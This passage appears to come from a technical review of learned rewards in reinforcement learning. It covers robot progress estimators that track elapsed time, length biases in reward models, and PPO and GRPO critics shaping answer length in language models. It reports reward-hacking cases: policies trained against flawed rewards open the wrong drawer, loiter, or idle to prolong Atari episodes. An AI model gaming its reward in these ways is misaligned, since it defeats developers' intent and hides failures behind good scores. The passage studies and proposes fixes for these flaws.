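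Wrong placements were harder to detect. No specialised model detected more than half of the falls in progress that followed them, and no general-purpose model detected more than 35%. Putting a product in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the basket against the instruction. A model can make this mistake even if it responds only to visual input and ignores elapsed time.

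The benchmark results also cast doubt on whether shuffling still helps. When Liang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, its average F1 for rises and falls was 0.528 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.564 with ordered frames and 0.621 with pairs of neighbouring frames. In the prompt for ordered frames, they told the model that scores can fall and that elapsed time alone is not evidence of progress. GVL's original comparison did not include this explanation. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of shuffling.

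### Sorting finished attempts

Many of the same models work well for picking the best finished attempt. Liang and colleagues ranked executions by Robometer's final score, and every execution in the top tenth was a complete success. RoboReward has a very low falling F1, but 93% of the executions in its top tenth were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete attempt at a task 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

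A model may be good enough to filter training data but not to reward each movement, because a final score can depend on what the last frames look like, while a step-by-step reward depends on small differences between neighbouring predictions. Some models don't fit this pattern. TOPReward, which uses a general model's probability that the task is complete, picked the best attempt less often than chance. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting falls from a single camera, but it gave half of the failed attempts in the first two suites a score typical of a success.

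### Rewound videos

Several groups have changed the labels, the inputs or both to try to stop progress models from relying on time. The evidence for most of these fixes comes only from their developers' experiments, because Liang and colleagues did not test *ReWiND*, *TimeRewarder* or *Event2Reward*.

*ReWiND* plays a successful video up to some frame $i$ and then runs it backwards for a few frames. The progress label rises to $i/T$, where $T$ is the number of frames in the original video, and then falls to $(i-j)/T$ after $j$ rewound frames. If the rewinding starts just after the robot grasps a cup, the video looks as if the robot is losing its grip. Because the label falls as time passes, a model that only tracks elapsed time no longer fits the training data.

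*ReWiND* also limits what its model can learn about time by attaching a position code only to the first frame. Designers normally attach one to every frame, because the network needs some information about frame order to tell pulling from pushing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues worried that with a code on every frame, the model could "cheat" by reading progress from the codes.

They tested both changes on simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The first column below is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time on successful demonstrations, much like VOC. The second shows how well the model ranked attempts that failed, nearly succeeded or succeeded.

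| | Agreement with time on new demonstrations | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full *ReWiND* | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With a position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The last row is unusually clear evidence of the shortcut. With more information about time, the model scored better on demonstrations but became worse at judging attempts, so anyone using a VOC-style score to choose between the two versions would have picked the wrong one.

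In tests on a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with *ReWiND*'s reward raised the average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person told the system when the robot had succeeded, so the progress estimates were not the only source of reward.

Liang and colleagues raise the objection that a dropped object does not look like a video played backwards. In a rewound grasp, the cup returns smoothly to where it started and the gripper opens around it, whereas a cup that is really dropped falls, tips over and rolls somewhere new. *Event2Reward* adds that editing a successful video cannot create failures that the video never contained, such as a cup lying on its side under the table.

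The ablation shows that rewinding helps despite this, perhaps because a model can learn that an empty gripper means less progress than a full one, however the cup was lost. But the ablation tested whether the model ranked whole attempts correctly, which a model can do without detecting when a drop happened. Robometer also trains on rewound videos, and it detected 26% of all falls in Liang and colleagues' benchmark. This suggests some of what a model learns from rewound videos applies to real setbacks but much of it does not, although other parts of Robometer's training could also explain the result.

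### Signed distances between frames

*TimeRewarder* never asks how far through the video a frame is. It takes two frames, $u$ and $v$, and predicts the signed distance between them:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

The distance is positive if $v$ comes later and negative if it comes earlier. Training includes pairs in both orders, so the model can't learn to predict a positive distance for every pair. When a robot stands still, successive frames look alike in either order, so the best prediction is close to zero. During policy training, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next one, plus a bonus for success.

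Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ten simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task. Policies trained with rewards from these models reached nearly perfect success on nine of the tasks within 200,000 steps. Without the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks, pushing an object with a stick and putting a ball through a hoop. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the model without reversed pairs rewarded them as partial progress.

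Tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion, like the drawer example, remain difficult because the same pair of images can mean progress at one moment and a setback at another. The labels are also still time differences, so when a demonstrator pauses to search, pairs of images from the pause get a positive distance even though the task has not progressed. Reversing the pairs does not fix this.

### Comparisons between attempts

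Time labels make sense only for successful demonstrations, so they leave a large amount of failed robot data unused. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this data by training a model to make two kinds of prediction. The model predicts the fraction of time elapsed, $t/T$, for each frame of a successful demonstration, and it predicts which of two attempts does the task better. The comparisons can include failures because someone can often say that a success beats a failure without being able to say how complete the failure was at each moment.

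If better attempts tended to be longer or shorter than worse ones, a model trained to compare attempts could use length as another shortcut. Robometer therefore receives eight frames from each attempt during training, whatever the attempt's length.

An ablation on scenes outside the training data shows what the comparisons add.

| Training | VOC | Ranking of finished attempts | Score gap between success and failure |
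|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking measure doubled and the gap between successes and failures quadrupled, while VOC barely changed. On a real robot, training a policy with Robometer raised its success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward.

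Comparing whole attempts does not show the model when things went wrong. A failed attempt may contain a minute of useful work, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery. This may explain why Robometer ranks finished attempts so well in the newer benchmark but predicts a rise in 74% of the steps where the task state falls. *Event2Reward* also found cases where Robometer's step-by-step rewards seemed to do harm. On one set of simulated tasks, policies trained with Robometer reached 56% success, compared with 66% for policies trained with only the task's own reward. On another set, Robometer helped substantially.

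### Labels from real setbacks

*Event2Reward* trains on moments when a real robot stalled, lost progress or recovered. It is hard to say whether a robot that has dropped a cup is 20% or 30% of the way through its task, but easy to say that it has made less progress than just before the drop. Annotators therefore mark the event and a reference moment, and the model learns only the direction of the change. For a drop followed by a recovery, the penalty on a frame in between is

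$$\ell = \big[\,p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}},\, p_{\text{recovered}}) + m\,\big]_+^2$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. There is no penalty if the model's estimate is at least $m$ below its estimates for both the moment before the drop and the recovery. Successful demonstrations without such events still provide ordinary time labels.

The best evidence for this method is an experiment on four simulated tasks that measured the policy's average success rate over training. The rate was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with comparisons between whole attempts added, and 36.7% with event relations added. When the researchers kept the same mixture of training data but switched off the event penalty, the rate fell to 19.1%, so the gain did not come from seeing more failures.

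Event relations do not work well alone. A model that continued training with only these relations ordered the most events correctly, but its predictions varied by an average of just 0.002 within an episode, too little to be a useful reward. The time labels, though crude, set the scale of the predictions. Even when trained with both, the model satisfied only 54% of the relations in new episodes where the robot lost progress and never recovered, up from 42% with time labels alone.

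At the last stage, a person took about a minute to mark events in five imperfect attempts at a new task. On three real insertion tasks, policies trained for half an hour succeeded 60% of the time with *Event2Reward* and 38% with Robometer.

Liang and colleagues describe a related approach, World Value Models, which keeps, repeats or reverses stretches of a demonstration. When a frame repeats, its label stays the same, which teaches the model that time can pass without progress. But the robot in a repeated frame is perfectly still, while a robot that gets stuck in practice often keeps moving. ReTVL avoids artificial reversals by using real recordings and learning preferences between moments around each retry, but it requires people to find and mark the retries.

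Even after training on real videos that people had annotated with failures and recoveries, VLAC-Cut detected only 15% of the cases where the robot lost something it had already achieved. Its falling F1 was still the highest of any specialised model that used a single camera.

### When the target is time

RynnValue's target is the number of seconds left, so it should depend on time, as the earlier comparison of slow and fast runs showed. If a robot drops a cup with 12 seconds to go and needs 8 more to pick it up again, the correct prediction rises from 12 to 20.

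The training labels nevertheless have the same problem as $t/T$. In a successful demonstration, the time remaining is $T - t$, which falls by one second every second, so a countdown fits the labels if the model can estimate the total length. The countdown becomes wrong when the robot gets stuck. RynnValue tries to prevent this shortcut by sampling frames at random intervals, shuffling their order and limiting what information its value predictions can use from one another.

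In Liang and colleagues' benchmark, the larger version of RynnValue had a VOC of 0.52 and a falling F1 of 0.236. The time remaining in a successful video falls steadily, so an accurate RynnValue would have a VOC close to 1. Its low VOC therefore doesn't show that its estimates are independent of elapsed time. Its falling F1 is slightly higher than Robometer's, but the difference means little because three quarters of the specialised models' scores are between 0.15 and 0.25.

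### Training a policy against a frozen reward

All of these tests score existing videos. *CriticHack* instead trains a policy against a fixed visual reward model. Before this training, the robot in the drawer task opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of episodes and made the wrong-object mistake in 14.1%. Training against Robometer's estimate of success raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-object rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-object rate almost unchanged.

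Robometer had seemed reliable beforehand because most failures were easy to recognise, as the robot achieved very little. It scored a random success from the untrained policy above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

The earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies each episode's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, explains why both outcomes grew. Under light training, the frequency $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to how its average reward compares with the overall average:

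$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

The reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. Both scored well above average, so training produced more of both, even though the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than the right one.

This gives developers a check they can run before training. They collect episodes from the initial policy, label the kinds of failure they care about, and see whether any kind scores higher than the episodes it could replace. The prediction held in all nine of *CriticHack*'s main studies, and it was made in advance for seven of them.

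*CriticHack* also repaired the reward by using the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then scoring the new images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned any reward. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points. On a real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward. The method needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it would not work for training done entirely on real robots.

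The same formula applies to an estimator that tracks only elapsed time. If all episodes have the same length, they get the same total reward, so no outcome scores above average and training favours none of them. An estimator that mixes time with visible activity is riskier. A robot that fumbles near the goal until time runs out could score well above one that fails early, and training would then produce more fumbling along with more successes. Before training, developers could check for this by comparing the scores of stalled episodes with the average, although *CriticHack* tested its check only on wrong-object failures.

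## When does a longer or shorter episode earn more by itself?

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change which episodes earn more, because they all gain the same amount. But many episodes end when the agent finishes the task, crashes or writes an end marker, so the agent partly controls how long they last. A positive constant then encourages the agent to prolong episodes, and a negative one encourages it to end them early.

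### A constant in the reward for each step

Suppose the reward model gives the reward that developers want, $r_t$, plus a constant $c$ at every step. Without discounting, an episode of $T$ steps earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t + c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + cT$$

For example, suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a task, and the reward model also mistakenly gives 0.3 points per step. Finishing in 50 steps earns 10 + 15 = 25 points. Waiting for 200 steps without finishing earns 60. If an episode can last at most 200 steps, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then finish, for 70 points.

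A much smaller mistake would still matter, because loitering for 200 steps earns more than finishing in 50 whenever $c$ is above 0.067. Discounting reduces this advantage but does not remove it. With $c = 0.3$ and a discount factor of 0.99, finishing in 50 steps earns about 18 points and loitering for 200 earns about 26.

A negative constant has the opposite effect. At −0.3 points per step, finishing in 50 steps earns −5, while crashing after five steps earns −1.5.

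One source of such a constant is the clock-like progress rewards described earlier, which give the same reward at every step. Another is the way developers train reward models on comparisons.

### Why clips of equal length cannot fix it

When people compare two recordings of behaviour, the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between their total rewards. For clips $A$ and $B$ with $L_A$ and $L_B$ steps, that difference is

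$$\sum_{A} r_t - \sum_{B} r_t + c\,(L_A - L_B)$$

If the clips have the same length, the last term is zero, so every value of $c$ fits the comparisons equally well, however many there are. The value of $c$ then depends on incidental choices, such as how developers rescale the reward.

T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), learned to play Atari games by training reward models on 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play per game. For most games, it compared pairs of clips of equal length, between 50 and 100 observations. Before training a policy, T-REX passed the learned reward through a logistic function to control its scale. The function's output is always between 0 and 1, so every step earned a positive reward.

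T-REX also paired clips so that the clip from the better recording never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues suggest that this encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. Because of this pairing, a reward that simply rises with time would fit many of the comparisons.

Neither choice did obvious harm in most games, because a player usually has to stay alive to score. T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games. But in Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, though a positive reward at every step would also push the policy towards longer games.

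Comparing episodes of different lengths makes it possible to learn $c$, but it also confounds length with skill. Better players tend to last longer, so the reward model may attribute the effect of their skill to length.

### A policy that does nothing

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, tested whether this had happened. Their method, Bayesian REX, finds many reward functions that fit the ranked recordings and predicts a policy's total reward under each one. They applied it to four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real game score. The predictions generally followed the scores, but better policies also tended to play for longer. To separate the effect of score from that of length, they added a policy that never pressed a button.

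The table compares that policy with policy D, which had the highest score of the four in every game. The reward per step is the mean prediction divided by the average number of steps. The cautious prediction is the 5th percentile across the reward functions.

| Game and policy | Game score | Average steps | Mean predicted reward | Reward per step | Cautious prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, policy D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 0.019 | 31.5 |
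| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 0.001 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, policy D | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 0.014 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, policy D | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 0.025 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 0.025 | 842.5 |
| Enduro, policy D | 200 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 0.135 | 192.9 |
| Enduro, does nothing | 0 | 3,322 | 245.9 | 0.074 | −31.7 |
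| Space Invaders, policy D | 598 | 848 | 150.5 | 0.177 | 63.8 |
| Space Invaders, does nothing | 0 | 504 | 18.8 | 0.037 | 3.8 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, doing nothing had a higher mean prediction than any of the four real policies because its episodes were longer. In Breakout, a player who never releases the ball cannot lose it. Doing nothing earned less per step than policy D in Beam Rider and Breakout, but it lasted many times longer. In Seaquest, doing nothing and policy D both earned 0.025 per step, so the learned reward was close to a count of steps. In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing did not prolong the game, and it ranked below all four real policies.

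The cautious prediction exposed the problem in Beam Rider, where the reward functions disagreed sharply about the idle policy. Because it relies on such disagreement, it cannot reveal a mistake that nearly all the reward functions share. It was less useful in Breakout, where the idle policy still ranked above policy A, and it failed in Seaquest.

Adding a recording of the idle policy, ranked below the others, worked better. In Seaquest, one such recording cut the mean prediction for doing nothing from 2,471.6 to −321.7. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added an idle recording and one of very good play, and the prediction fell from 41.2 to −5.0. This repair requires someone to think of the failure first. A less obvious failure occurred in Beam Rider, where a policy produced by an earlier version of Bayesian REX survived for a long time by moving rapidly left and right between two of the enemies'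 firing lanes.

As a further test, one of the researchers played Space Invaders in several different ways. In one game he or she hid behind a shelter for 938 steps and scored nothing, and in another shot only at alternate columns, scoring 315 points in 728 steps. Bayesian REX predicted a reward of 83.0 for hiding and 56.2 for shooting. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, it predicted 32.4 for hiding and 34.6 for shooting, and the three highest-scoring games had the three highest predicted rewards. Comparing equal lengths made the evaluation fairer, but a policy trained on the same reward could still earn more by hiding for longer.

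### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

The formula that turns a model's output into a reward can also favor long or short episodes. In adversarial imitation learning, a model called a *discriminator* learns to tell an agent's steps from an expert's, and the agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares three common formulas for computing the reward from $D$.

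| Reward | Sign | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Always positive | Favours staying in the episode |
| $\log D$ | Always negative | Favours ending it |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | Either | Often favours ending it early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert |

They illustrate the first formula with an expert who moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to a goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A discriminator trained on both gives almost no reward for the step back, which the expert never takes. It gives $D = 1/2$ for the step from 1 to 2, a reward of 0.69 with natural logarithms, and $D = 2/3$ for the step to the goal, a reward of 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The agent can therefore earn more than the expert by repeating a step that the expert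 takes once.

On some tasks, this bias makes a reward look better than it is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must move forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step, so the reward was a constant 0.69. The agent saw no demonstrations but scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward has captured the task.

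### What an ending is worth

Reinforcement learning represents the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and which normally pays zero forever. Zero sounds neutral, but it is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore have the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too, based on whether the expert's episodes reach it. If that reward is $r_{\text{end}}$, the total from the final step onwards is

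$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $s_T$ and $a_T$ are the last situation and action. A constant added to every reward, including $r_{\text{end}}$, now adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every episode, whatever its length. In the loitering example with a discount factor of 0.99, the mistaken 0.3 per step would give both robots 30 points. The robot that finishes would also receive about 6 points for the task, so finishing would win.

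Kostrikov and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and no correction for episode endings, the arm failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the full method, which learns the value of ending an episode, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

### Deadlines and interrupted episodes

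Some episodes end only because the training program stops them. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that developers need to treat this differently from a real ending. At a *termination*, the task is over and the agent can earn nothing more, for example because the robot has fallen or a real deadline has passed. A *truncation* happens when the program stops the episode for convenience, often to restart from a new position, although the agent could have continued.

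The difference affects what the critic learns. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the critic's training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot never falls and earns 1 point for each step it stays upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, every state is worth 100 points. If the program stops the episode and records a termination, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. The robot may have been in the same position earlier in the episode, when the target was close to 100, so the critic learns a misleading average of the two.

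When Pardo and colleagues corrected this in Hopper, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps from training episodes of a few hundred steps. It also did much better than the standard agent.

If a task has a deadline, the right value depends on the time left. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump, earning 1 point and then losing 1 at every remaining step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

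The same error appeared in a task where the agent had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. A critic that received the time remaining learned that value falls as the deadline approaches, because there is less reward left to collect. A critic without this information slowly learned a constant. The falling estimate was right, so a test that rejected every value function correlated with elapsed time would have rejected the accurate critic and kept the inaccurate one.

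Hiding time can therefore help a progress estimator but harm a value function. The choice also depends on whether the deadline will still apply after training. In Hopper with a real deadline, the agent that was given the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained distance, but it would be a bad strategy for a robot meant to keep going.

Language models have deadlines too, because developers limit how many tokens an answer can use. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic's value for maths answers fell when the model used up its token budget without making much progress. This is correct if the model is less likely to finish in time. The critic was worse at locating mistakes, as its value fell when the model identified a contradiction but not at the earlier step that caused it.

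### Critics that undervalue the start of an answer

A critic can also change how long answers are when the reward itself ignores length. The PPO algorithm uses a critic to estimate each token's *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome looks after that token than expected:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's value before token $t$, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later changes count for less. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

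Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. Even so, the model's answers soon became much shorter and less accurate. Since the reward did not depend on length, the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

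Yuan and colleagues had followed the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, so it tends to give incomplete ones low scores, especially at the beginning. As a critic, it therefore assigns higher values as the answer becomes more complete, even if the answer is no more likely to be right. Each rise counts as a positive $\delta$. They found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage was inflated.

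An extreme case helps explain why such an error affects length. If a critic's value depended only on position, like a progress score that only tracks time, the critic could not favour one argument over another with the same length and outcome. But it could still change when the model stops, because the advantages would depend on where the answer ended.

A second problem is that, at the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places earlier. The critic's targets for early tokens therefore come mostly from its own later estimates and contain almost no information about whether the answer was right.

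Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before letting the policy learn, they trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy, using the actual outcomes as targets. During the main training, they kept $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, so the final reward reached every token in full, but used a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy to reduce noise. They argue that using separate values of $\lambda$ adds no bias. The value subtracted at the current token adds none, but when $\lambda$ is below 1 the advantage also includes the critic's values for later tokens, so some of the critic's errors still affect the policy.

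Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a $\lambda$ for the policy that depends on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$$

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights on later changes now add up to about 5% of the answer's length, instead of 20 tokens regardless of length. The first tokens of a long answer still depend mainly on the critic, because the final reward is many times that distance away.

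The table shows accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The two studies used different set-ups, so the results are best compared within each column.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
| Full method without training the critic first | – | 11% |
| Full method without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 29.4% | 33% |
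| Full method without the length-dependent $\lambda$ | – | 45% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 60% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 48.8%, but that run allowed longer answers, so the result is not fairly comparable with the 5.6%. *VAPO* made seven changes to PPO, and removing any of the three critic-related changes in the table did more harm than removing any of the other four.

Training the critic first also stopped answers from collapsing in length. This supports the explanation based on early tokens, but the extra training also improved the critic in other ways that may have contributed. Yuan and colleagues note that the critic first learned the right range of values and then, more slowly, which tokens were useful.

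### Critics that barely change within an answer

More recent studies find that PPO critics can have the opposite fault. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value at intermediate points in an answer by having the policy finish the answer several times from each point and measuring the share of correct endings. These estimates often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's value stayed nearly flat, which the researchers call *value flattening*. They chose their individual examples because they had large jumps, but a broader comparison showed the same pattern.

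Part of the explanation is that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final outcome $R$. If the critic's values $v_t$ have an average of $m$ and a variance of $s^2$ over the answer, its mean squared error is

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] = (R - m)^2 + s^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer, even when the true value changes. With unlimited data, the critic could still learn the right values, because the same opening would sometimes lead to a correct answer and sometimes to a wrong one. In practice, the same long opening rarely appears twice in the training data. Yuan and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda = 1$ for the critic to avoid losing reward information, but this gives every token in an answer the same target and so creates some pressure towards flat values.

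Neighbouring tokens also provide little independent information, because two successive inputs to the critic differ by only one token and produce nearly the same training update. Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic on only three widely spaced points per answer. In one model, this reduced the critic's error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Policies trained with the new critic also did better on reasoning tests.

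In *SPPO* (2026), the critic's values for right and wrong answers to ten randomly chosen problems typically overlapped until the last few tokens. *TPPO* (2026) also reports that standard critics fail to track how value changes along an answer. Such a critic provides little signal for separating useful reasoning from extra text, though it does not reward length directly. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic, but the way it averages over tokens can also affect length.

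## When answers lengthen and accuracy rises in training, does one cause the other?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model's answers became longer as its accuracy improved. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned by GRPO from a reward for correct final answers in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Because the reward did not depend on length, many readers took the longer answers as the cause of the better results, or at least as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

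The curves would look much the same if training had improved the model's maths and lengthened its answers for unrelated reasons. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped. A higher limit can raise accuracy only by letting some answers run longer, so the jump is evidence that the model needed more tokens on some problems. It doesn't explain why answers had been growing before then.

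### How GRPO can favour long wrong answers

For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage, $A_i$. The original formula divides by the answer's length, $|o_i|$, so each token's weight in the update is $A_i/|o_i|$.

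Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight answers are right. The advantage is then +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

| Weight per token | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong answer | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100. A model that is stuck might guess after 100 tokens, or carry on to 1,000 and still be wrong. Neither answer earns any reward, but training discourages the opening of the short one more strongly, so the model becomes more likely to carry on. Among right answers, dividing by length has the opposite effect, because the short ones get more encouragement per token.

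The net effect on average length is hard to predict. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the encouragement for right answers has the same total weight as the discouragement for wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the bias matters little in a single GRPO step, but more in GSPO, a related algorithm. Over many steps, however, a model could learn to write short answers to problems it usually solves and long answers to those it usually gets wrong.

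It is also unclear whether this bias affected R1-Zero, because the version of GRPO printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length.

### Training without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides every answer's total by the same constant, such as the maximum length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation.

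They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept growing only with GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The biases that Dr. GRPO removes can therefore explain the growth late in training, but not the earlier growth, which also happened without them. Dr. GRPO makes two changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

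Liu and colleagues also compared R1-Zero with the model it started from, using 500 maths questions. The average length of right answers had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and that of wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, so a tendency to prolong wrong answers is unlikely to be the full explanation. The extra text also didn't reliably show better reasoning. The starting model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "aha", and on nearly half of the questions tested, R1-Zero's answers that reconsidered earlier steps were no more accurate than those that didn't.

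Researchers still disagree about the best way to average. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes updates noisier. Another option is to average over all the tokens in a group, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this gives longer answers more weight. If wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, they get twice the total weight.

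### When the reward is negative

PPO can also lengthen answers. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined divide by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens next. Because the final reward hardly reaches early tokens when $\lambda = 0.95$, its total effect is about the same in a long answer as in a short one. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, gives an average loss of roughly

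$$L \approx -\frac{R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. If $R$ is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Since training lowers the loss, Fatemi and colleagues argue that negative rewards make answers longer and positive rewards make them shorter.

Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. The answers still grew longer, which is good evidence that length can grow without a rise in accuracy. They also emphasise that the loss fell as answers grew, but this correlation is weaker evidence. The loss has length in its denominator, so longer answers would reduce it whatever made them longer.

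When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same model on four unsolvable olympiad problems, its answers shrank instead, to fewer than 80 tokens. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model remains. They suggest that short answers incur less of this penalty. Whether failure makes answers longer or shorter can therefore depend on the algorithm.

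Under both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose while answers became shorter on AIME problems that the model sometimes solved. Further training on eight maths problems cut average answer length by 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 40% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science and engineering questions. On the three maths tests, both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points.

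Fatemi and colleagues think Liu and colleagues oversimplify the role of dividing by length in GRPO, because the sum over an answer's tokens also grows with its length. They reach the same conclusion about the direction of the effect by considering the marker that ends an answer. Discouraging a wrong answer also discourages its end marker, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. This would happen without the division too, and might explain some of the growth in length under Dr. GRPO.

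### Extra reasoning by the same model

Another way to study length is to leave the model unchanged and vary how much it can write. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B on 60 AIME problems.

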